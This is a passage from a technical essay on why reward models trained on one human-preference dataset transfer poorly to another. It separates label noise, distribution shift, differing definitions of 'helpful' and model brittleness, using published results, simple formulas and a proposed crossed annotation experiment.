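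The transfer results are also consistent with the RAIL and Anthropic datasets sharing an origin. The Llama model trained on fewer than 8,000 RAIL pairs comes within 2.3 points of the one trained on 42,254 Anthropic pairs. Responsible AI Labs probably took conversations from HH-RLHF and changed the responses, the labels or both, but the evidence is circumstantial. The paper that Le and colleagues cite for the dataset does not settle the question. In it, Verma and colleagues use no preference pairs and instead score the values that Anthropic's assistant Claude expressed in 308,210 conversations.

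If the two datasets share conversations, good transfer between them is weak evidence of how well a model handles new prompts. Transfer scores could even overstate ordinary accuracy, because conversations in one dataset's training data might reappear in the other's test data. The test would then be closer to an experiment that keeps the same prompts and changes the criteria for judging responses. Good transfer would therefore reveal more about the definitions, since it would show that labels produced under a scheme with eight named dimensions fit the intuitions of Anthropic's workers fairly well.

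### How much of the shortfall comes from weaker labels

Le and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from labels that a weaker model produced. Researchers use it to simulate the future problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people. In the Llama experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model learned from the original labels for half of a dataset and then labeled the other half. An 8-billion-parameter model then learned from those new labels.

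This setup makes it possible to split the shortfall in two. Let $A(m, T)$ be the accuracy of model $m$ on target dataset $T$. Write $m_T$ and $m_S$ for strong models trained on the original labels of the target dataset and the source dataset, and $w_S$ for a strong model trained on weak labels from the source dataset. Then

$$A(m_T, T) - A(w_S, T) = \big[A(m_T, T) - A(m_S, T)\big] + \big[A(m_S, T) - A(w_S, T)\big]$$

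The first bracket is the shortfall that exists even with original labels, and the second is what weak labels add. For the Llama model that learned from weak HelpSteer3 labels and faced Anthropic's helpful pairs, the figures are

$$72.6 - 54.4 = (72.6 - 61.0) + (61.0 - 54.4)$$

so about 11.6 of the 18.2 points remain with original labels, and weak labels add 6.6.

That is an unusually bad case. Averaged over all 24 transfers, 5.22 points remain with original labels, and the addition depends on how the strong model learns:

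| Training method | Points added by weak labels |
|---|---|
| Naive: copy the weak model's labels directly | 1.15 |
| Confidence-based: also encourage confident predictions, so that the strong model copies fewer errors | 1.05 |
| SEAM: the strong model writes reasons based on principles, and the weak model chooses the label | 2.83 |
| Representation anchoring: penalise changes to the strong model's internal states | 0.23 |

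With every method, most of the average shortfall would remain even if the weak model made no mistakes. This does not rule out mistakes in the original labels. The split also does not show what caused the 5.22 points, because the datasets differ in many ways at once.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that naive weak-to-strong training often fails when the data changes, and can leave the strong model worse than the weak one that supervised it. They tested images and text classification as well as preferences, so the problem is not limited to data labeled "helpful".

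### What representation anchoring repairs

Representation anchoring is Le and colleagues' way of limiting the representation drift that they suspect makes reward models brittle. As a language model reads a response, it computes a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers from which the reward model then derives its score. During training, Le and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original language model and penalise the distance between the two models' hidden states:

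$$D(x, y) = \frac{1}{Td} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the trained model's hidden state at token $t$ of the response, $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's, $T$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of each hidden state. The training loss for a pair is the usual preference loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of $D$ for the two responses. Le and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$, and the smallest, 0.0001, worked best because a heavier penalty also kept the model from learning the preferences.

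When the Llama model was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpful pairs, anchoring raised its accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%. A model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels reaches 61.0% without anchoring, so anchoring made up for the weak labels but barely reduced the rest of the shortfall. Confidence-based training also reached 61.0% on this transfer, although on HelpSteer3 itself it was less accurate than anchoring (71.9% against 77.6%).

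Some evidence supports Le and colleagues' explanation of why anchoring works. They froze the trained models' hidden states and fitted a linear scorer to them using the original HelpSteer3 labels. This scorer got 60.0% on Anthropic's pairs with the anchored model's states and 55.1% with the naive model's. Other ways of limiting change, such as stopping training early or penalising changes in the model's parameters, helped less on this transfer. However, the model that drifted least did not get the best results, so staying close to the original model is not enough.

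Anchoring did not improve the same transfer with Qwen. On Anthropic's pairs, the naive model got 59.4%, the anchored model 56.8% and a model trained on original HelpSteer3 labels 58.4%. A model trained on Anthropic's data got 71.3%. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to did not fix the shortfall. Le and colleagues conclude that preserving representations cannot remove every mismatch between two datasets' preferences.

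Surprisingly, the Qwen model trained with SEAM on HelpSteer3 did better on Anthropic's pairs (67.6%) than on HelpSteer3 itself (64.2%). Qwen models trained with SEAM on Anthropic's own data and on UltraFeedback got 67.6% and 68.0% on Anthropic's pairs, so the choice of training dataset hardly mattered. Their labels probably came mostly from what Qwen had already learned about good answers in general. If so, Qwen could already predict Anthropic's labels fairly well, and fitting HelpSteer3's labels closely made it worse at this. The closely fitted model may have learned a shortcut, or HelpSteer3's annotators may have wanted something that Anthropic's workers did not. The SEAM results for Llama were lower and varied more, from 56.4% to 62.9%.

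Poor transfer also makes reward models less accurate when they are used to select responses. Le and colleagues had the anchored Llama models pick the best of four UltraFeedback responses, where chance is 25%. The model trained on UltraFeedback picked the right one 55.5% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the model trained on HelpSteer3 and 45.2% for the one trained on Anthropic's helpful data.

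### Whether the training pairs cover the test

A reward model cannot learn a preference that its training pairs never reveal. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, express this idea as a number called connectivity. Take two scoring functions, $f$ and $g$, that a reward model might learn. Connectivity compares how much they disagree about the training pairs with how much they disagree about the test responses, and takes the worst case:

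$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f, g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\text{Var}_{\text{test}}(f - g)}$$

$\Delta f$ is the difference between the scores that $f$ gives to the two responses in a pair, and the variance is taken over responses to the same prompt. Suppose $f$ and $g$ differ only in how much they reward humour, and no training pair contains a joke. Then $\Delta f = \Delta g$ for every training pair, so the numerator is zero. If the test responses contain jokes, connectivity is also zero, and we could not tell which function is right from any amount of such training data.

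The other quantity that matters is the margin, the gap between two responses' true scores. Estimation errors rarely reverse a wide gap. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, when the true scoring function is one the model could learn, accuracy is with high probability at least

$$P(|\Delta r^*| \geq k) - \frac{C}{k^2 \lambda_{\text{conn}}}$$

for any positive $k$. The first term is the share of test pairs with a true margin of at least $k$. $C$ grows with the complexity of the reward model and shrinks with the number of training pairs. Low connectivity makes the second term large, so the guarantee becomes weak.

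They then measured both quantities on real data. For each of four datasets, they trained a linear scorer on 10,000 pairs, using fixed embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B. They tested all four scorers on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, which a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, had relabeled.

| Training dataset | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
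| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The Reddit data has the smallest margin but the highest connectivity, and it transfers better than both datasets that contain safety comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues take this as evidence that good transfer needs both margin and connectivity, but with four datasets the evidence is only suggestive. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and transfers slightly better, which connectivity alone would not predict.

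The embeddings were fixed, so changes in the model's internal states during training cannot explain why the HH-RLHF scorer was 8 points behind the UltraFeedback one. A linear scorer can still learn a shortcut, however. Neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's workers supplied the test labels, so the UltraFeedback scorer's advantage does not come simply from having the same judge in training and testing. Familiar prompts and responses probably helped. GPT-4 and Skywork-Reward-V2 may also rate responses similarly, in which case part of the advantage would still come from the labels.

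### An older comparison: composition, size and noise

In 2024, Shen and colleagues compared preference datasets by training reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and votes from LMArena, then testing them on RewardBench. UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety, regardless of the number of training pairs. One would expect such differences if the datasets measure somewhat different things or cover different material.

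Dataset size mattered much less. Training on more pairs often did not improve RewardBench results and sometimes made them worse, and 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Le and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since models trained on RAIL, by far their smallest dataset, transfer very well.

Shen and colleagues also flipped training labels at random. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on their own datasets, and they tolerated the noise similarly well on RewardBench. The noise mostly made the models less confident, pulling their predicted probabilities toward 50%, but reversed few of their choices. Careless annotation would therefore have to be very common to hurt transfer much. Systematic errors can do more damage, because a model can learn them and repeat them on the next dataset.

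### Reward models trained on large mixtures

Many recent reward models learn from large, curated mixtures of preference data and reach much higher accuracy on benchmarks. A broad enough mixture might make the differences between datasets unimportant. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) provides a small test of this. One of its three training datasets is Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a curated collection of about 80,000 pairs.

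| Trained on | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Skywork | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | **72.2%** | 74.0% | 71.1% |
| Skywork | 61.9% | **92.6%** | 71.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 58.1% | 82.6% | **81.1%** |

The Skywork model is right on 92.6% of pairs from its own collection but only 61.9% of pairs from HH-RLHF. On UltraFeedback, it does barely better than the HH-RLHF model. The HH-RLHF model's 71.1% on UltraFeedback is close to the 71.5% Le and colleagues found, so that result seems robust. The UltraFeedback model's 58.1% on HH-RLHF is lower than their 64.7%, probably because Nikulkov used both parts of HH-RLHF and a helpfulness model tends to do badly on the harmless part.

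The Skywork model's 61.9% on HH-RLHF may not reflect a weakness in the model, because careful people would not score much higher. When Yeh and colleagues relabeled HH-RLHF pairs and preferred one response, they agreed with the original worker at most two-thirds of the time. But a model trained on HH-RLHF scores 72.2% on the same test. Random labeling mistakes don't explain this gap, because they lower both models' scores and can't be predicted. HH-RLHF therefore contains a consistent preference or error that models don't learn from the curated collection.

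Nikulkov's own training method makes a reward model's score meaningful partway through a response. It raised accuracy from 71.7% to 75.4% for models trained on Skywork and tested on UltraFeedback, but lowered it from 58.1% to 56.5% for models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on HH-RLHF. Like anchoring, the method helped with some pairs of datasets and not with others.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether reward models can adjust to different preferences at all. Zhou and Li had language models write four responses in contrasting styles to each of 1,097 requests, then write a new prompt for each response that made it the best of the four. For a request about the meaning of armed robbery, a terse, formal response is best when the user wants a precise legal definition, and a longer, chatty one is best when the user is preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

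Each response is the right choice for one prompt and the wrong choice for the other three, so a reward model whose scores didn't depend on the prompt would get 50% of the pairs right and pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, got 70.0% of the pairs right, and no model picked the best response more than 49.3% of the time. Strong reward models therefore adjust their scores to what the user wants, but far from reliably. An older Skywork model built on Llama-3.1-8B got 64.7% of the pairs right, and the newer version, also built on Llama-3.1-8B, got 68.0%.

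A reward model trained on a mixture of datasets may also score well on a target dataset for reasons other than transfer. If the mixture includes pairs from the target dataset, the model has already trained on examples of that dataset's standard. If a reward model with similar training produced the target's labels, as may be the case in Pukdee and colleagues' test, agreement may reflect a shared standard more than a better measure of helpfulness.

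RMGAP is also limited because its prompts state or strongly imply the preferred style, which prompts in preference datasets seldom do. The person with the wine-stained jumper did not say whether they wanted a list of steps or a question about the fabric, and you can't tell from the prompt whether the judge worked for Anthropic or NVIDIA. A reward model could follow every stated preference perfectly and still have to guess which unstated preference the label reflects.

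## Separating label noise, distribution shift and different definitions

A Llama reward model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference agrees with Anthropic's workers on only 61.0% of their helpfulness pairs. Some of the workers' labels may be wrong, the two datasets' annotators may define "helpful" differently, or the model may misjudge unfamiliar pairs. A simple formula shows how these causes combine and why a transfer test alone cannot separate them. The formula is illustrative and relies on a strong assumption about errors.

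### Three factors in one accuracy figure

Consider one pair from the target dataset, the one used for testing. Four verdicts on it matter. $M$ is the reward model's choice and $L$ is the recorded label. $S$ is what a careful judge would choose by the training dataset's standard, and $G$ is what a careful judge would choose by the target's. Write +1 for a verdict in favour of the first response and −1 for the second. Any verdict multiplied by itself gives 1, so

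$$ML = (MS)(SG)(GL)$$

Each product in brackets is +1 if the two verdicts match and −1 if they don't. Let $T$ be the transfer accuracy, which is how often $M$ matches $L$. The average of $ML$ is then $2T - 1$. Let $q$ be the model's accuracy by its own training standard on the target's pairs, $c$ the share of those pairs on which the two standards agree, and $e$ the share of the target's labels that are wrong by the target's own standard. If the three kinds of mismatch occur independently, the averages multiply:

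$$2T - 1 = (1 - 2e)(2q - 1)(2c - 1)$$

Label noise raises $e$, and different definitions lower $c$. Distribution shift and brittleness both lower $q$, so the formula cannot tell them apart.

Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, the model is 90% accurate by its own standard, and the standards agree on 80% of pairs. Then $2T - 1 = 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.384$, and transfer accuracy is 69%. A model that is 80% accurate would get the same 69% if the standards agreed on 90% of pairs. A developer who knows $T$ and has a good estimate of $e$ still cannot tell these cases apart.

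A second reward model, trained on the target's own labels, removes one unknown. Its training standard is the target's standard, so $c = 1$. If its accuracy is $T_0$ and its accuracy by the target's standard is $q_0$, then $2T_0 - 1 = (1 - 2e)(2q_0 - 1)$. Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{2T - 1}{2T_0 - 1} = \frac{2q - 1}{2q_0 - 1}\,(2c - 1)$$

The label error rate cancels out, because wrong labels reduce both models' above-chance accuracy by the same proportion.

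### What the Llama and Qwen results imply

For the transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's helpful pairs, Le and colleagues' Llama results give

$$\frac{2 \times 0.6098 - 1}{2 \times 0.7264 - 1} \approx 0.485$$

If the HelpSteer3 model is as skilled on these pairs as Anthropic's own model, then $2c - 1 = 0.485$, and the two standards agree on about 74% of them. If the standards are identical, the HelpSteer3 model has less than half of the other model's above-chance skill. Intermediate combinations fit equally well:

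| Skill, as a share of the target's own model | Pairs on which the standards agree |
|---|---|
| 100% | 74% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 90% |
| 48.5% | 100% |

Knowing the label error rate would narrow this range. When Yeh and colleagues relabeled HH-RLHF pairs, their reversals were compatible with an error rate of 21%. At that rate, the model trained on Anthropic's labels would match the workers' standard on about 89% of pairs, although it matches only 72.6% of the labels. The workers' standard and HelpSteer3's would also have to agree on at least 69% of pairs, because with less agreement even a model that applied HelpSteer3's standard perfectly would score below 61.0%.

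In the reverse direction, from Anthropic's helpful data to HelpSteer3, the ratio is about 0.605. Assuming equal skill, the standards agree on about 80% of pairs. The 74% and 80% are compatible because $c$ depends on which pairs the judges compare. For example, two groups may agree about recipes but disagree about emotional support. Wang and colleagues also removed pairs with strong disagreement from HelpSteer3, and standards probably differ on those pairs. Because the test sets are small, each estimate has a margin of error of about five or six points.

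The next table applies the same calculation to all six helpfulness transfers. It shows the share of pairs on which the standards agree, assuming equal skill.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic helpful | 74% | 70% |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic helpful | 82% | 80% |
| Anthropic helpful | HelpSteer3 | 80% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 86% | 84% |
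| Anthropic helpful | UltraFeedback | 89% | 96% |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 93% | 90% |

Comparing the two columns partly checks the method. The judges' standards don't depend on which language model a researcher trains, so the columns should match if the equal-skill assumption holds. They differ by two to seven points, which sampling error could largely explain. But the columns might also match when the assumption is false, if both model families lose similar amounts of skill on unfamiliar pairs.

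The assumption fails for harmlessness, because the Llama model trained on Anthropic's harmless part does better on PKU-SafeRLHF (92.64%) than PKU-SafeRLHF's own model (89.28%). The ratio is 1.09, which would mean that the standards agree on 104% of pairs. Still, none of the three factors can exceed 1, so $c$ must be at least as large as $T$. If errors are independent, the two standards therefore agree on at least 93% of these pairs.

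### When errors are not independent

If judges and models share a bias, their errors can coincide, which makes the standards look more alike than they are. For example, both Anthropic's workers and HelpSteer3's annotators might sometimes pick a worse response because it is longer. Reward models trained on either dataset could learn to do the same, and would be scored as correct when they matched the workers' mistakes. If this added five percentage points to both Llama models' accuracy on Anthropic's pairs, their accuracy without it would be 56.0% and 67.6%, and the implied agreement would fall from 74% to 67%.

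A bias found only in the target has the opposite effect. If Anthropic's workers had a habit that other annotators didn't share, such as rewarding links that don't work, the Anthropic model could learn it and the HelpSteer3 model could not. Subtracting five points from the Anthropic model's accuracy alone would raise the implied agreement to 81%.

Close calls also break the independence assumption. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with no errors and no difference between the standards. On the other half, 30% of labels are wrong, both models are 70% accurate, and the standards agree 70% of the time. The standards then agree on 85% of all pairs, but the formula gives 96%. Labels and models are already unreliable on the hard pairs, so a difference in definition lowers accuracy only a little further. If definitions differ mostly on close calls, as seems likely, the percentages in the table are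 too high.

### The correction for attenuation

Random errors weaken, or attenuate, the correlation between two tests, so two tests of the same trait can appear to measure different ones. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation between tests $x$ and $y$, and $\rho$ is the estimated correlation without random error. The reliabilities $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are each test's correlation with a repetition of itself.

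If verdicts are coded as +1 and −1 and each side wins about half the time, the correlation is twice the share of matches, minus 1. Two independent rounds of labels with error rate $e$ then have a correlation of $(1 - 2e)^2$, which is their reliability. Dividing the correlation between two datasets' labels by the square roots of their reliabilities removes the error terms and leaves $2c - 1$. The ratio $(2T - 1)/(2T_0 - 1)$ works similarly, but it uses the target's own reward model in place of a second round of labels from the original judges.

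Preference datasets rarely include repeated judgments of the same pair by the same person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If every change was due to random error, with the same error rate $e$ in each round, then $(1 - 2e)^2 = 0.36$, so about 20% of the judgments in each round were wrong.

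Suppose two groups with this reliability judge the same pairs. If they also match on 68% of pairs, the corrected correlation is 1, and their standards are the same. If they match on 60%, the corrected correlation is 0.20/0.36 ≈ 0.56, and their standards agree on about 78% of pairs. Without repeat labeling, a developer would know only that the groups disagreed on 32% or 40% of pairs.

When nobody has repeated the judgments, researchers can randomly split the existing ratings into two halves and correlate the halves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses this method to correct the correlations between language models' self-descriptions and human ratings of their behaviour. The method requires several ratings per item, so it won't work on HH-RLHF, which has only one label per item.

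### New topics under the same labeling policy

Another way to separate the causes is to change only the topic and keep the labeling policy the same, so that different definitions should not affect the results. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained assistants on one topic and tested them on another. They measured the assistants' responses instead of reward-model accuracy, so their results do not fit directly into the formula.

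In their cleanest test, the researchers trained the language model OLMo-3-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF's cybercrime data and tested it on both cybercrime and violence, which share the same guidelines and annotator pool. They used KTO, a method that learns from responses marked desirable or undesirable. The model's share of safe responses rose from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence. The gain on violence was almost three-quarters as large as the gain on cybercrime, even though the model had no preference data on violence.

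The training method made a large difference. With DPO, the same model's safety score on violence ranged from 3 points above its score on cybercrime to 17 points below, depending partly on the training that came before DPO. The rubric stayed the same, so this range is evidence that training can affect how well a preference carries over.

Training on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts improved a Llama-3.1-8B model's summaries of news articles almost as much as its summaries of Reddit posts. Its win rate against human-written references rose from 45.0% to 89.9% on Reddit posts and from 16.0% to 58.1% on news articles. Karouzos and colleagues see the resulting 32-point gap as a sign of over-specialisation, but the gap was already 29 points before training.

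Another comparison better isolates the effect of the source material. The researchers had a larger language model write new summaries, of Reddit posts in one experiment and news articles in the other, and always labeled them as preferred over the dataset's original ones. On news, the assistant trained with DPO on the Reddit pairs won 62.9% of the time, and the one trained on the news pairs won 78.5%. Both experiments used the same labeling rule, so different definitions cannot explain the gap of almost 16 points.

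Keeping the policy constant is harder with Reddit votes. Karouzos and colleagues also trained assistants on the forum AskEngineers and tested them on AskCulinary. Their win rates there were usually within eight points of those on AskEngineers. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one assistant wrote mostly about fat, smoke and fire risk. An AI judge rated such answers as helpful. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for a cooking forum, the assistants trained only on AskEngineers lost three to four points. Voters on the two forums may therefore want different things, even though both vote for answers they like.

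Two datasets can also produce different reward models, even if their judges have the same preferences, when they differ in how often they compare each pair of responses. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores that best fit the judges' preferences on average, weighted by how often the dataset compares each pair. The weights matter when no set of scores fits every preference. Suppose that, for the wine stain, judges prefer the list of steps to the clarifying question, the question to a web link, and the link to the list, each 70% of the time. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the responses get equal scores. If it seldom compares the link with the list, the list gets the highest score and the link the lowest, even though judges prefer the link to the list.

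### Ratings and preferences on the same pairs

The same annotators gave both ratings and preferences for HelpSteer2, so the dataset allows a test in which only the answer format changes. Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on the ratings and the preferences, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The best model trained only on preferences, using a method that gave more weight to strong preferences, scored 92.7. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which ignores the strength of preferences, scored 91.5. So the choice between ratings and preferences makes little difference if the training method uses all the information in the labels. Training first on ratings and then on preferences raised the score to 93.7, so each format seems to contain some information the other lacks.

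Other experiments found a much larger effect. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and direct comparisons separately. The two disagreed on 58% of pairs judged by people and 59.4% of pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo. These figures count a tie in one format and a slight preference in the other as a disagreement. Some of the disagreement is also ordinary noise, because individual annotators matched the majority's comparison only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called the responses equal.

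Bansal and colleagues then used reward models trained on each kind of label to select an assistant's responses. When people compared the results directly, the comparison-trained model improved the assistant's win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the responses separately, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively. A test in one format can therefore favour a model trained in that format, even if the judges have the same idea of quality.

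Whether comparison or rating is the better format may depend on the judges. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), art experts judged the same paintings on the same qualities in both formats and agreed with one another more when comparing than when rating. Dsouza and Kovatchev, whose annotators had only light training, found little difference between the formats for AI responses.

### New criteria on the same pairs

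No study seems to have directly tested two datasets' helpfulness rubrics on the same response pairs. Researchers have more often changed the criterion, as PKU-SafeRLHF does by labeling helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The re-scoring of UltraFeedback for safety also changed the judge, so its results can't separate the rubric's effect from the judge's.

For *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for automatically written literature surveys, experts compared surveys separately on outline, content and references. Their preferences on outline and content matched 69.4% of the time, but their preferences on content and references matched only 55.6% of the time, little better than chance. Judges can evidently assess criteria separately when the criteria concern visibly different parts of a text.

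MultiPref is closer to the datasets discussed here. It contains 10,461 pairs of AI responses, each judged by two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Each annotator gave an overall preference and separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses these judgments to predict a rater's overall preference. Its rule picks a winner only if one response is better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other. The rule contradicted the rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that rater's own judgments on the three criteria, and in 28.8% when it used the average judgments of the other three raters.

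The raters therefore seem to disagree mainly about which response is more helpful, truthful or harmless, and much less about how to combine the criteria. However, raters who already favour a response may score it higher on every criterion, which would also produce a figure as low as 0.6%.

The 28.8% could come from noise or from different readings of the criteria. Using one other rater instead of the average gave almost the same disagreement, roughly 30%. That is close to the 32% of comparisons in which participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed their minds, so random error alone could produce it. But the two studies used different people and pairs, and MultiPref has no repeated judgments to check this.

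Pan and colleagues also kept the pairs and the judge constant while changing the instructions. They used pairs of answers to simple problems, such as unit conversions, in which each answer was better on a different criterion, such as completeness or concision. When the rubric did not explain how to weigh the criteria, the language model GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 judgments. When they told it to pick a winner only if neither criterion was sacrificed, it never picked one. The required output format also changed, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

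An explicit rule removed less disagreement on MultiPref. In 23 pairs, all four human raters agreed on how the responses compared on every criterion, and each response was better on at least one. GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments under the explicit rule, because it judged the criteria differently from the raters. A more detailed rubric can therefore specify how to combine helpfulness and truthfulness without resolving disagreement about what is helpful.

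### Changing only the training

Changing the training method while keeping the labels and pairs constant tests for brittleness, because better training can raise $q$ but cannot change $c$. When Le and colleagues transferred models from UltraFeedback to Anthropic's helpful pairs, representation anchoring raised accuracy from 62.7% to 66.6% for Llama and from 63.5% to 65.2% for Qwen. This closed about 38% of the shortfall for Llama and 22% for Qwen, so at least that much of the shortfall came from how the models learned. The rest could also be brittleness that anchoring doesn't fix.

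Le and colleagues used anchoring only with labels from a weaker model. Anchoring a model trained on the original labels would be a better test of the difference between two datasets. If the HelpSteer3 model then came close to 72.6% on Anthropic's pairs, different definitions could not be the main reason it scored 61.0% without anchoring.

### A fully crossed test

A more complete experiment would keep the same pairs and vary both the rubric and the annotator pool, as in Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod design, with rubrics as the traits and pools as the methods. Crowdworkers and experts would judge pairs from both HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3 under three rubrics: Anthropic's helpfulness instructions, NVIDIA's helpfulness guidelines and a harmlessness rubric. They would use each rubric in a separate session, so that judgments under one had less influence on judgments under another, and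 repeat the task a few weeks later.

The results in this table are invented. Each figure is the percentage of pairs on which two sets of judgments match, and bold figures show how often people matched their own earlier judgments. "A" is Anthropic's helpfulness rubric, "N" is NVIDIA's helpfulness rubric, and "H" is the harmlessness rubric.

| | Crowd, A | Crowd, N | Crowd, H | Experts, A | Experts, N | Experts, H |
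|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, A | **75** | | | | | |
| Crowd, N | 70 | **75** | | | | |
| Crowd, H | 55 | 52 | **75** | | | |
| Experts, A | 75 | 70 | 55 | **82** | | |
| Experts, N | 70 | 75 | 53 | 76 | **82** | |
| Experts, H | 55 | 53 | 75 | 56 | 53 | **82** |

The crowdworkers' judgments under the two helpfulness rubrics match on only 70% of pairs, but the workers match their own earlier judgments on only 75%. On a scale where chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, these rates are 0.40 and 0.50. Correcting for label noise gives a correlation of 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, so without noise the two rubrics would agree on about 90% of pairs. Judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness match on only 52% to 56% of pairs, so in this example they clearly measure different qualities.

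Campbell and Fiske's criteria require judgments by different pools of annotators under the same rubric to match more often than chance. They should also match more often than judgments under different rubrics, whether by different pools or the same one. The harmlessness rubric passes these tests against both helpfulness rubrics. The two helpfulness rubrics fail the same-pool test against each other, because experts' judgments under the two rubrics match on 76% of pairs, while crowdworkers' and experts' judgments under the same rubric match on 75%. This is the desired result, since the two rubrics are supposed to measure the same quality.

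Such tests are hard to pass even for measures designed to be distinct. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the criteria to six personality traits in language models simulating users. Measures of the same trait had a clearly positive correlation in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% of the tests met all three criteria.

Each explanation of poor transfer predicts a different result in the crossed experiment:

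| Explanation | Repeated judgments | The two helpfulness rubrics, after correction | What improves transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Often differ | Agree on nearly all pairs | Cleaner labels, especially in the test |
| Distribution shift | Mostly match | Agree on nearly all pairs | New training pairs of the missing kind, judged by the old rubric |
| Different definitions | Mostly match | Disagree on many pairs, often with the same features | Relabeling the training pairs by the target's rubric |
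| A brittle model | Mostly match | Agree on nearly all pairs | A different training method on the same pairs and labels |

Human judgments alone can separate label noise from different definitions, but they can't separate distribution shift from brittleness, because neither changes the human results. The last column therefore requires training new reward models. The causes can occur together, and then the size of each improvement matters more than which row fits best.

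The experiment should also record who made each judgment. Researchers could then use the differential item functioning test that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest to look within a pool for groups that read "helpful" differently.

Collecting one judgment for each combination of 2,000 pairs, three rubrics, two pools and two rounds would take 24,000 judgments. That is about a fifth of the number behind HelpSteer3-Preference, which required at least three annotators for each of its 40,476 samples, or over 120,000 judgments. The experiment would estimate the rate of agreement between the two helpfulness rubrics to within about five percentage points.

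Repeating part of MultiPref would be a cheaper start. The dataset already has two pools of raters and three criteria, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found conflicting preferences in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. If the original raters judged a few hundred of those pairs again, researchers could estimate how much of the disagreement was random. They would still need a second helpfulness rubric to find out whether "helpful" means the same thing in two datasets.

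## What happens when datasets are mixed

Many developers train a reward model on several preference datasets at once. If the datasets' judges mean different things by "helpful", the model has to learn from both definitions, and nothing in the training data identifies which one applies.

### What goes into a mixture

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used mixture of ten public datasets that together contain 848,965 pairs. The table gives each dataset's share of the pairs and of the prompts.

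| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs | Share of pairs | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 | 40% | 19% |
| UltraInteract (reasoning problems) | GPT-4 | 161,927 | 19% | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 115,396 | 14% | 34% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit votes | 93,301 | 11% | 9% |
| CodeUltraFeedback | GPT-3.5 | 50,156 | 6% | 3% |
| HelpSteer | Human annotators | 37,131 | 4% | 3% |
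| PKU-SafeRLHF | Human annotators | 26,874 | 3% | 2% |
| Three smaller datasets | GPT-4 | 24,155 | 3% | 7% |

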